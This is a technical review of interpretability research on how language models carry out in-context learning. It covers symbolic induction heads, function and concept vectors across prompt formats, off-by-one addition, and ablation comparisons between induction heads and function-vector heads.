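Symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads as function-vector heads, and mostly not ordinary induction heads. Across all heads, the patching score for symbolic induction heads had a correlation of 0.82 with the function-vector score, but only 0.13 with the prefix matching score. However, both the patching and function-vector scores come from ABA and ABB prompts, so their correlation does not show that these heads also carry antonymy or translation.

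### A network that applies the rule differently

A model can have symbol abstraction heads without the other two groups of heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small on only ABA and ABB problems. Three heads in an early layer passed the tests for symbol abstraction. They attended from the third word of the example to its earlier copy, and their outputs depended on the rule, not the words.

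To apply the rule, however, the network seemed to rotate the residual stream at the last position. In early layers, the two query words occupied separate subspaces, one for each role. Later layers read the answer from a single subspace. The right word was already in that subspace under one rule, while under the other the layers gradually rotated the stream to move the right word into it. The evidence for the rotation comes from plots and linear decoders, so it is weaker than the causal evidence for the abstraction heads.

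Li and Webb also measured whether the network represented the roles independently of the words. They subtracted the average activation for role A at the third word of the example and added the average for role B, or the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which the model then gave the answer for the opposite rule. It depended heavily on how varied the training data were:

| Training data | Flip rate |
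|---|---|
| 200 different examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 different examples | 100% |
| 100 words, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 words, 10 rules | 95% |

The third row is the most informative because its networks could already solve new problems that used familiar words. They had probably learned which words tend to occur in which role. After much longer training, they also developed roles that the intervention could swap.

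Networks made only of MLPs, with no attention heads, also had high flip rates. A successful swap of two role vectors is therefore good evidence that a network uses abstract roles, but not that it uses the three groups of heads that Yang and colleagues found.

### Adding the vector for a rule

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tracked the three groups of heads in smaller models as the number of examples increased. Gemma 2 2B needs more examples than Llama 3 70B, and its accuracy on ABA rose from 17% with one example to 99% with ten. Mostly the same heads had the largest effects in each group throughout, and those effects grew with more examples. On ABB, the patching score of the strongest symbolic induction head rose from 0.9 with one example to 7.4 with ten.

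Wessel then tested whether these heads could work with no examples. She gave the model a prompt containing only two query words, such as "tree^stone^". She then replaced the outputs of 7 symbolic induction heads and 9 retrieval heads with their outputs from a ten-example prompt that ended in the same two words. Accuracy rose from 1% to 56% when the examples followed ABA, and from 8% to 73% when they followed ABB. Replacing only the retrieval heads' outputs gave 18% and 43%, so answers carried over from the other prompt explain only part of the increase.

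Patching the symbolic induction heads also had an effect when the two prompts shared no words. In Gemma, patching these heads alone raised ABA accuracy from 1% to 23%, compared with 31% when the query words were the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, sharing words made almost no difference.

In a further experiment, Wessel built a function vector for each rule from the average outputs of 29 heads on ten-example prompts. She multiplied each vector by 25 and added it at the last position before layer 12 of Gemma's 26. Then she repeated the test with one group of heads set to zero. The table shows accuracy on 200 example-free prompts per rule.

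| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Rule vector | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| Rule vector, without symbolic induction heads | 65.0% | 89.0% |
| Rule vector, without retrieval heads | 13.0% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The results suggest that the vector functions much like the output of the symbolic induction heads. On ABB, the model doesn't need these heads once it has the vector, so the retrieval heads can probably use the vector directly. On ABA, removing the symbolic induction heads eliminates about a quarter of the improvement, so they may strengthen the signal or convert part of it into a form that later heads can use.

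The retrieval heads are still needed, however, because the vector is the same for every prompt. It can indicate that the answer has role A, but not that the word in that role is "tree". Similarly, an antonym vector needs other components to find the opposite of "big". The strongest retrieval heads are in layers 18 to 25, well after the point where Wessel added the vector, so it can affect them.

The results call for caution because Wessel did not remove nine unrelated heads as a control, so some of the drop in accuracy after removing the retrieval heads could reflect general damage. The vector also had to be unusually strong. It raised ABA accuracy to only 2% at its natural strength and to 55% at ten times that strength, but accuracy fell back to 22% at 100 times. The earlier patching experiment used natural strengths, so it is better evidence for what the heads do in an ordinary run.

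Wessel also tried puzzles that combine a pattern with a step along the alphabet, such as "a b c → a b d". The same symbolic induction head and retrieval head were strongest in these puzzles, but the leading abstraction heads were different. With two examples, Gemma solved 89% of puzzles that moved the last letter forward, but only 18% of those that moved the first letter back. In the backward puzzles, the pattern was easy for Gemma but the step was hard, since it got the unchanged last letter right every time and the changed first letter right in only 24% of cases.

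### Choosing an item and changing it

With a two-item query, ABA tells the model to copy the first item and ABB the last. The vector that Todd and colleagues combined to name the capital of the last country in a list depends on a similar choice. They added the vectors for the last item and the first capital, then subtracted the one for the first item. This works exactly if each function vector is the sum of a part p that chooses the item and a part c that changes it:

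(p_last + c_copy) + (p_first + c_capital) − (p_first + c_copy) = p_last + c_capital

The first-item and copying parts cancel. If a vector also contains a part specific to one combination, such as "the capital of the first country", that part remains and may interfere.

In GPT-J, the combined vector did better than ten examples for capitals and worse for antonyms. In Llama 2, it also did worse than the examples for antonyms, but for capitals the result depended on the size of the model:

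| Task on the last item | 13B, examples | 13B, combined vector | 70B, examples | 70B, combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country capital | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Antonym | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Past tense | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| English to French | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Company that makes a product | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

A combined vector can score low for reasons other than failed addition. In the 70B model, even a vector extracted directly from translation examples scored only 0.13, so a single vector of this kind represents the task poorly however researchers obtain it. For capitals in the 13B model, the direct vector scored 0.73, about twice as high as the combined one, so in that case the addition did lower the score.

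The best evidence for separate parts comes from the 70B model, whose combined vector did at least as well as the direct one on all eight tasks that Todd and colleagues tried. But they did not identify the heads that carry each part.

### Off-by-one addition

In off-by-one addition, the examples show sums with answers that are one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and the model has to complete "3+3=" with 7. Unlike a successor head's mapping from 6 to 7, the rule of adding one to the sum must come from the examples, because the model learned in training that the answer is 6.

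*Function Induction and Task Generalization* tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on sums with numbers up to 999. In each prompt, the right answer differed from all the example answers, so the models could not copy it. All six learned the task to some extent and improved as they saw more examples. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight examples.

The researchers traced the process in Gemma-2 9B with path patching, which changes one component's output only along the route to another chosen component. They found three groups of heads. Previous-token heads attend from each example answer to the equals sign before it. The model has probably computed the ordinary sum, 2, by that equals sign, so these heads can detect that the actual answer, 3, differs from it. At the last equals sign, function induction heads attend to the example answers and write the "+1" step. Consolidation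 heads in the last two layers then seem to combine this step with other information about the answer.

The structure resembles literal induction, in which a previous-token head writes information that a later head uses. But these heads retrieve a change to apply to a new number, not the token that an induction head retrieves.

Gemma needed six function induction heads to do off-by-one addition. With 16 examples, it got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs from a prompt of ordinary sums, the score fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

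To see what each head contributes, the researchers added its output as the model processed prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the normal answer, x, is 3. No single head produced the whole function. One promoted x + 1, another promoted all digits greater than x, and others suppressed x or x − 1. Adding the outputs of nine heads, including three weaker ones, produced a clear preference for x + 1.

The heads' outputs also changed when the examples used an offset of −2, −1 or 2. One head contributed mainly when the offset was −2 or 2, but with an offset of 1 it still helped by suppressing the ordinary answer. Successor heads, in contrast, have their step built into the OV circuit.

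These heads are not the ones that Todd and colleagues found. In Llama 2 7B, the function-vector heads are all before layer 20, while the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31. The researchers suggest that the extra step happens late because the model has to finish the ordinary sum first. The same six heads in Gemma also helped shift multiple-choice answers by one letter and encode letters with a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Removing them did not completely eliminate these abilities, so other heads must contribute.

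Addition in base 8 shows the limits of this mechanism. Some sums have the same answer in base 8 as in base 10, such as 60 + 16 = 76. Others need a correction: 25 + 16 is 41 in base 10 but 43 in base 8, and 13 + 35 is 48 in base 10 but 50 in base 8. Even with 32 examples, Gemma handled the three types very differently:

| Correction needed | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 93 |
| Last digit only | 14 |
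| Both digits | 16 |

When the model made a mistake, it usually gave the base-10 answer. It could learn from examples to add a constant but rarely learned when to add it.

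## Whether the same relation gives the same vector in another prompt

A function vector from prompts such as "hot: cold, up: down, big:" may represent antonymy in general, or only antonymy in prompts with this layout. A user can also ask for an opposite with a multiple-choice question that offers "conceal" among four possible opposites of "unveil", or by telling the model to create an opposing term. If the vector represents the relation itself, it should be about the same for all three kinds of prompt.

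### Seven relations in three formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this with seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, translation, past tenses, plurals, categories (apple → fruit) and effects (rain → wet). They wrote 50 prompts for each relation in each of three formats.

| Format | Examples per prompt | Antonym example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | 5 | resistant: susceptible | a word |
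| Open-ended, French | 5 | a pair of French opposites | a French word |
| Multiple choice, English | 3 | unveil: (a) optional (b) mild (c) con (d) conceal | a letter |

The researchers studied Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B. To find function-vector heads, they patched average outputs into scrambled prompts, as Todd and colleagues had done, but averaged the effects over all three formats. They then added up the top heads' outputs for each prompt, which gave 1,050 function vectors per model.

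For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts. Within one type of prompt, the vectors were very similar even when the relations differed, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B.

The vectors still grouped by format when the researchers changed the multiple-choice prompts so that the model had to answer with the word itself, so the difference does not come from answering with a letter. The researchers also looked for heads that might carry the relation in every format. In Llama 3.1 70B, three heads ranked among the top ten for all three formats. Within multiple-choice prompts, the outputs of these heads grouped by relation, but they were also nearly perpendicular to the same heads' outputs in open-ended prompts.

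Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a function vector encodes something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", and that it has no general antonym part that a linear method could pick out. The first conclusion fits the data well, but the second goes further than these similarities allow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that function vectors have four components:

| Function vector | Open-ended | Multiple choice | Antonym | Plural |
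|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, open-ended | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plurals, open-ended | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antonyms, multiple choice | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The two open-ended vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.90, while the two antonym vectors have a similarity of only 0.10, even though they contain the same amount of "antonym". A large format component can hide a small component that the vectors share. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing them would be a fairer test.

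Patching between formats suggests that the heads' outputs share something useful. When average outputs from correct multiple-choice prompts in Llama 3.1 70B were patched, one head at a time, into scrambled open-ended English prompts, the strongest head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. Outputs from French prompts raised it by up to 0.41. Patching from open-ended English to multiple choice had a largest effect of only 0.02, perhaps because the model also has to match the word to one of the listed options.

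### Choosing heads by what they represent

Patching selects heads by their effect on the answer. Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs depend on the relation rather than the format. They used representational similarity analysis, a neuroscience method that compares systems by checking whether they represent the same inputs as similar.

For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They then marked each pair with 1 if both prompts showed the same relation and 0 if they did not, whatever their formats. The head's score is

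concept score = ρ(similarities, marks)

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the values and ignores their size. Here are two heads with invented similarities for four prompts:

| Pair of prompts | Same relation | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms open-ended, antonyms multiple choice | 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Plurals open-ended, plurals multiple choice | 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
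| Antonyms open-ended, plurals open-ended | 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Antonyms multiple choice, plurals multiple choice | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Antonyms open-ended, plurals multiple choice | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Antonyms multiple choice, plurals open-ended | 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Head A responds mostly to the format and scores 0. Head B gives its highest similarities to the two pairs with the same relation and scores 0.83, the maximum for this set of marks. In the real experiment, each head had about 550,000 pairs, of which 14% showed the same relation.

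A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest concept scores. It is therefore the same kind of object as a function vector, but with a different rule for choosing the heads. The two rules mostly choose different ones. The table shows how many heads the two lists have in common:

| Model | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
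| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

In every model, the five best heads for one job were all different from the five best for the other. Further down the rankings, some heads do both jobs to a degree. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the two top-100 lists share 28 heads, while two random lists of 100 would share about ten. Both kinds of head are most common in similar layers.

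Concept vectors grouped by relation across formats, although they retained some information about the format. In Llama 3.1 70B, their mean similarity within a type of format was 0.55, compared with 0.90 for function vectors. The grouping by relation is partly a result of the method, because the researchers chose heads that showed it. A better test is to add the vectors to a new prompt and observe the effect.

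### Six vectors for the opposite of "salty"

The steering experiment used prompts with two possible continuations. Each contained three pairs showing one relation, two pairs translating English into French, and then a query. Without intervention, the models usually continued with the translation. The researchers added a vector for the other relation at the last token and measured how much the probability of that relation's answer rose.

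In one prompt, the first three pairs were antonyms and the query was "salty". Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French translation, and only 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added antonym vectors from each format. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
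| Open-ended English | sweet +56, fresh +16, bland +6 | sweet +49, fresh +8, bland +3 |
| Open-ended French | su +31, dou +27, frais +5, fade +5 | sweet +54, fresh +9, bland +3 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, A +1 | sweet +35, fresh +12, bland +4 |

The function vector from French prompts still steers the model toward an opposite. "Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet", while "frais" and "fade" mean "fresh" and "bland". The vector carries both the relation and a preference for French. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts makes the model start an answer such as "(d)", although this prompt has no options. All three concept vectors lead to "sweet".

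The preference for French appeared across relations in the two larger models and was negligible in the smaller ones. Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of the French translation almost as much as those from French prompts. The vectors seem to carry a general signal for translation or for a foreign language, and the French words in the prompt may then determine which language the model uses.

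To test whether concept vectors mean "English antonym", the researchers reversed the languages and gave the model three pairs of Spanish opposites, two Spanish–English translations and the query "vivo" (alive). Concept vectors from English antonym prompts steered the model towards "muerto" (dead), the Spanish opposite. The concept vector therefore strengthens the relation, but the prompt determines the language of the answer.

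### Strength against consistency

When the source and test prompts had the same format, function vectors generally raised the probability of the right answer more than concept vectors did. When the formats differed, function vectors often lost much of this effect, especially if they came from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors had smaller effects but kept them more often when the format changed.

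Opiełka and colleagues also measured consistency separately from strength. They compared the model's full set of next-token probabilities after adding a vector from the matching format with those after adding one from another format. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets, which is zero when they are identical, was lower for concept vectors in all four models, by a larger margin for multiple choice than for French.

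These experiments used strong interventions. The researchers tried several strengths and numbers of heads on antonym prompts and kept the combination that worked best on average across formats. The best strength multiplied the vectors by 10 in three models and by 15 in Qwen 2.5 72B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best combination used only one head. Multiplying a function vector by 10 also multiplies its format component. This could help explain why a multiple-choice vector produces a bracket here, while one head's output at natural strength helped restore the right word in the patching experiment.

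A more basic limitation is that concept vectors had little effect on prompts with no examples, where the vector has to supply the whole task. They seem to need a prompt that already contains the relation, like the one with three antonym pairs before "salty". This may also be why no concept-vector head ranked among the top five in the patching experiments, even between formats. Patching into a scrambled prompt identifies heads that can restore a missing relation, so it would miss a head that only strengthens a relation already present.

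The researchers suggest two possible roles for these heads in ordinary prompts. The heads may detect the relation and pass it to function-vector heads, which execute it, much like the detection and execution features that Kharlapenko and colleagues found. Or they may belong to a backup circuit that works independently. The experiments do not show which is right. The search also favoured heads that represent all seven relations, so it could have missed a head that represents antonymy across formats but not the other relations.

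### Why vectors can survive a new template

Todd and colleagues found that GPT-J's function vectors kept much of their effect in 20 other layouts. This is compatible with these results because those layouts changed the labels and separators around the words but still required the model to answer a word with a word. Multiple choice changes how the model must use the relation and what kind of token it must output, so a vector can work across those layouts and still fail in multiple choice.

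Todd and colleagues measured whether a vector from one layout worked in another, while the claim that function vectors are nearly perpendicular is about the angles between them. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, measured both on 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight templates, which for antonyms included "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =" and "What is the antonym of X?"

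For each template, Nadaf subtracted the average residual stream without examples from the average with 15 examples:

v = average state with examples − average state without examples

In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors were 73.8% accurate in their own template and 74.4% accurate in the other seven. Across all tasks and models, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors barely predicted whether one would work in place of the other. After accounting for the task, similarity explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in accuracy. Many vectors with a similarity above 0.80 transferred poorly.

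Low similarity is therefore weak evidence that two vectors do different things. However, Nadaf's test, which used no multiple-choice templates, is easier than the multiple-choice one. Every template states its task, so the prompt already includes the instruction to give an antonym before the vector is added. The subtraction also removes much of what a template contributes with or without examples, and the accuracies are the best across the layers and strengths tried.

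*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "concept vector", but for the difference between a model's average activations on stories about a trait, such as honesty, and on stories about its opposite. In Qwen3-8B, these vectors were nearly the same across five prompt formats, with mean similarities of about 0.92 to 0.97. Changing the format in this way is a much smaller change than switching from open-ended to multiple-choice questions, because the stories stayed the same and the researchers averaged activations over the words of the story instead of using the position where the model prepares an answer.

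### Examples and instructions

A prompt can also specify a relation with an instruction, such as "Reverse the semantic meaning", instead of example pairs. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared function vectors from instructions with those from examples. They used about 50 tasks, most of them from Todd and colleagues, and had a larger model write instructions for each. They kept the five instructions that worked best for each task and model.

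An instruction has no example pairs to scramble, so the researchers needed another kind of uninformative prompt. They replaced the instruction with a string of tokens with about equal probability under the model, a piece of Wikipedia text, or an instruction for a different task. They otherwise followed Todd and colleagues' procedure.

Adding one of the resulting vectors to a prompt with only a query raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the heads that mattered for instructions were mostly not the ones that mattered for examples. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had 7 in common in Llama 3.2 3B and only 4 in Llama 3.1 8B, and these counts were the same in the base and instruction-tuned versions. The two kinds of prompt conveyed the task about equally well. The instruction-tuned 8B model got 85% right with either ten examples or a good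 instruction.

The effect of instructions was also spread over more heads. The table gives the average effect of one top-20 head in the instruction-tuned 8B model, in percentage points of probability:

| Heads selected with | In prompts with examples | In prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Davidson and colleagues point out that instruction heads have a larger effect in example prompts (0.37) than example heads have in instruction prompts (0.19). They infer that the model reads instructions partly through heads that play a minor role in learning from examples. When they built vectors from one set of heads using activations from the other kind of prompt, accuracy mostly showed the same asymmetry.

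The effects in the table are weaker evidence for this, because the strongest heads have larger effects in example prompts to begin with. In example prompts, instruction heads have 25% of the effect that example heads have. In instruction prompts, example heads have 28% of the effect that instruction heads have. In the other three models the researchers compared this way, the share is clearly larger for example heads than for instruction heads.

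If the two vectors carry different information, adding both should help more than adding either one alone. Adding both at the same layer did help more in three of the four main models. It didn't in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where that layer seems to have been a poor choice. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well as adding the two different ones. At least part of the benefit therefore comes from a stronger intervention, and the experiment doesn't show how much comes from combining examples with instructions.

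Instruction vectors worked better in models that had been further trained to follow instructions. The OLMo 2 family includes a version from after each training stage. Accuracy rose after training on sample answers and again after preference fine-tuning, which trains a model to favour some answers over others, but hardly changed after the final stage, reinforcement learning. Vectors from the finished models also steered several of the base models, so those models could already use the signal even when they produced a weaker version of it.

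### The same instruction, different heads

The method can affect the vector even when the prompts are identical. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) varied two steps in the procedure for instructions, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B.

The first was how to choose the 20 heads. Besides patching, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network from the answer's score, dividing it among the components that contributed to it. They marked the words that define the task in each instruction, such as "semantic opposite", and ranked the heads by how much of the score was passed back through their attention to these words. This takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt, and was on average about 500 times as fast as patching.

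They also compared two ways of applying the result. One added the sum of the heads' average outputs at a single layer, as Todd and colleagues did, and the other put each average back at its own head. Todd and colleagues had found little difference between the two methods on most tasks in GPT-J. Here, putting each average back at its own head improved average accuracy in every comparison, by up to 15.6 percentage points. Choosing heads by relevance also improved it in every comparison, by up to 19.4 points.

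Relevance and patching selected mostly different heads. When the researchers chose a separate set of heads for each task, both methods gave similar accuracy. The advantage of relevance therefore seems to be that it finds one set that works for many tasks, including translation and capitalisation, which hardly worked with the shared heads chosen by patching.

This weakens the comparison between examples and instructions. If two methods can yield mostly different heads for the same instruction and both sets work, a small overlap between example heads and instruction heads does not prove that the model uses separate mechanisms. It may have several sets of heads that each work for either kind of prompt, and each method may identify only one. Davidson and colleagues did at least use the same patching method for examples and instructions, and their three kinds of uninformative prompt gave similar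 sets of heads.

Pham and colleagues also examined all 41 errors their best method made on antonyms. In 17 cases, the model gave a reasonable alternative, such as "bad" where the list had "evil" as the opposite of "goodness". In 9, it began with a prefix or part of a word that could lead to a correct answer, such as "imp" for "impolite". Of the remaining 15, 6 were similar in meaning to the query, such as "enormous" for "huge", and 3 repeated the query. In these nine cases, the model kept the topic but did not give an opposite. Claude 3.5 Haiku did the same when researchers suppressed its "opposite" features. If only the 15 are counted as errors, the vector gave 96% accuracy.

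### Negation

Antonymy reverses a single word, while negation applies to part of a sentence. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not", and its scope, the part it negates, is "call customer service often". Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested whether GPT-J and Qwen3 4B could learn from ten examples to find the negation word or its scope, and whether function vectors could encode these tasks. The sentences came from a collection of reviews.

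The researchers asked for the scope of the negation in four formats. They also calculated how well simple rules would do, such as always answering "not" or treating everything after the negation word as its scope.

| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3 4B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the antonym of a word | 64.5% | 65.1% | – |
| Find the negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
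| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Mark each token with 0 or 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

All four scope tasks test the same knowledge, but the models' accuracy depended heavily on the form of the answer. So even before anyone tries to extract a vector, a model that can use a relation in one format may fail to show it in another.

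Yanaka and Yamamoto then added function vectors to prompts without examples. Like Todd and colleagues, they counted only queries the model had answered correctly with ten examples. Accuracy at finding the negation word was about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3. Accuracy at finding the negation's scope ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the model and format. They left out the format with zeros and ones because neither model could do the task in it.

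The high scores for the negation word are harder to interpret than those for antonyms. "Not" is the right answer for almost two-thirds of the test sentences, so a vector that just promoted "not" could do well without making the model search the sentence. An antonym vector can't succeed this way because each query needs a different word.

For the scope, the researchers suggest that the models may not infer the concept from the examples, or may have difficulty recognising that the task is to extract several tokens. Long answers can't be the whole explanation, because the function vectors also had little effect in GPT-J when the answer was only the last word. Task vectors, which replace the whole state at the last position, generally worked better than function vectors on these tasks. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that replacing the state can overwrite what earlier layers have computed, while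 adding a vector leaves it in place.

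## Which heads in-context learning depends on, and how they form

Researchers disagree about which attention heads matter most for few-shot performance, a model's accuracy on prompts that contain several examples of a task. Olsson and colleagues proposed induction heads in 2022. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in the same models and concluded that function-vector heads matter more.

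An induction head can't produce a missing antonym by copying, but it could still help, for example by moving information from earlier answers to the last position. Researchers therefore use ablation to find out which heads the model depends on.

### Separate heads with correlated scores

Yin and Steinhardt studied seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, which range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score, which is the average indirect effect that Todd and colleagues used. They then compared the top 2% of heads on each score.

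The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, so that overlap would be one to three heads. The function-vector heads also tended to be in slightly later layers.

However, the scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Removing the top 10% of induction heads is therefore likely to remove some of the top function-vector heads too.

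### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot performance on 19 tasks that they had not used to choose the function-vector heads, with ten examples per prompt. They replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of heads with averages and compared the drop in performance with the drop from removing random heads.

Researchers first compared the effects of removing function-vector heads and induction heads without accounting for heads that were both. Removing function-vector heads harmed in-context learning the most, but removing induction heads also did more harm than removing random heads. As the researchers removed more heads, the two effects converged, possibly because they were increasingly removing the same heads.

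They then repeated the experiment with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and when they removed function-vector heads, they skipped the top 2% for induction. Here is an invented example for a model with 100 heads, where the top 2% is two heads:

| Head | Induction rank | Function-vector rank |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 40 |
| Q | 2 | 60 |
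| R | 3 | 1 |
| S | 4 | 70 |

Suppose the top three induction heads are P, Q and R, and R is also the best function-vector head. Removing the top three without exclusion removes P, Q and R. Removing three with exclusion skips R and removes P, Q and S. If accuracy drops only in the first case, the cause is probably the removal of R.

With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it greatly. The gap grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind of head had similar effects. Yin and Steinhardt got consistent results when they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with the outputs of random heads.

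Choosing heads by these scores probably gives function-vector heads an advantage, because the function-vector score already measures a head's effect on answers in prompts with example pairs, while the induction score measures only attention in random text. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

The result is about heads that match identical tokens, not Yang and colleagues' symbolic induction heads, which are largely the same as function-vector heads. In-context learning can also depend on a set of heads separate from the function-vector heads, as off-by-one addition did in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*.

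### The loss at the 50th and 500th tokens

Much of the older evidence for induction heads used a different measure of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss early and late in a text. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference and write it so that higher is better:

token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

Here L₅₀ and L₅₀₀ are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens of many texts. A positive value means the model predicts better when it has more context. The texts don't have to contain examples of a task.

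Yin and Steinhardt computed this difference on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a public collection of training text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the difference more than removing function-vector heads did, even with exclusion. This gap was smaller in larger models. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more, so much of the disagreement comes from using "in-context learning" for two abilities.

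Induction heads affect this measure because ordinary text is repetitive. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training data completed a token pair that had already occurred in the same context. An ordinary model's token-loss difference rose suddenly during training, but this sudden rise disappeared when they left out positions where copying would give the right token.

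The measure can also fall when a model improves. Suppose training reduces the loss on the 50th token from 3.0 to 2.6 and the loss on the 500th from 2.5 to 2.3. The model now predicts both tokens better, but the difference between the losses has dropped from 0.5 to 0.3. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) studied models of up to 3 billion parameters and found that, in the largest ones, the token-loss difference declined during training while few-shot performance improved.

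*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) changed the training data to suppress or strengthen the formation of induction heads. Suppressing them made in-context learning worse, and strengthening them made it better. But the paper measured in-context learning by comparing the loss early and late in Wikipedia text, so the result doesn't settle whether the same is true of few-shot tasks.

### The case for induction heads

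The best evidence that induction heads matter for few-shot accuracy comes from *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024), which tested Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B. In some tasks, the model had to label a letter sequence "Foo" if it followed a pattern and "Bar" if it was random. In the repetition task, for example, "X H X H" is "Foo". In other tasks, the model had to label pairs of words, such as a fruit and an animal as "Foo" and a piece of furniture and a profession as "Bar".

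They took the heads with the highest prefix matching scores and replaced their outputs with averages. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy with ten examples, where guessing would give about 50%.

| Task | Full model | Without top 1% of induction heads | Without random 1% | Without top 3% of induction heads | Without random 3% |
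|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

The top 1% is only about ten of the model's 1,024 heads. The effects were mostly smaller in InternLM2-20B, but removing induction heads generally did more harm than removing random ones.

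Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary classification tasks, measuring how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In Llama 3 8B, removing the top 1% of induction heads reduced this improvement by 63.8% on the task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, while removing random heads reduced it by 11.8%. The other tasks showed the same pattern, except one on detecting hate speech.

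To test whether the heads help by matching, the researchers blocked only that part of their attention. In the word-pair tasks, they stopped the heads from attending from a token to any token that had followed an earlier one of the same category. From "grape", for example, a head could not attend to an animal that had followed another fruit. Blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing those heads completely. This suggests that the heads help by matching categories as well as identical tokens, although the researchers ran this test only on the artificial tasks.

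Yin and Steinhardt suggest that such experiments removed some heads that also act as function-vector heads. Crosbie and Shutova did not control for this, and they note that their method can't show whether other mechanisms contribute.

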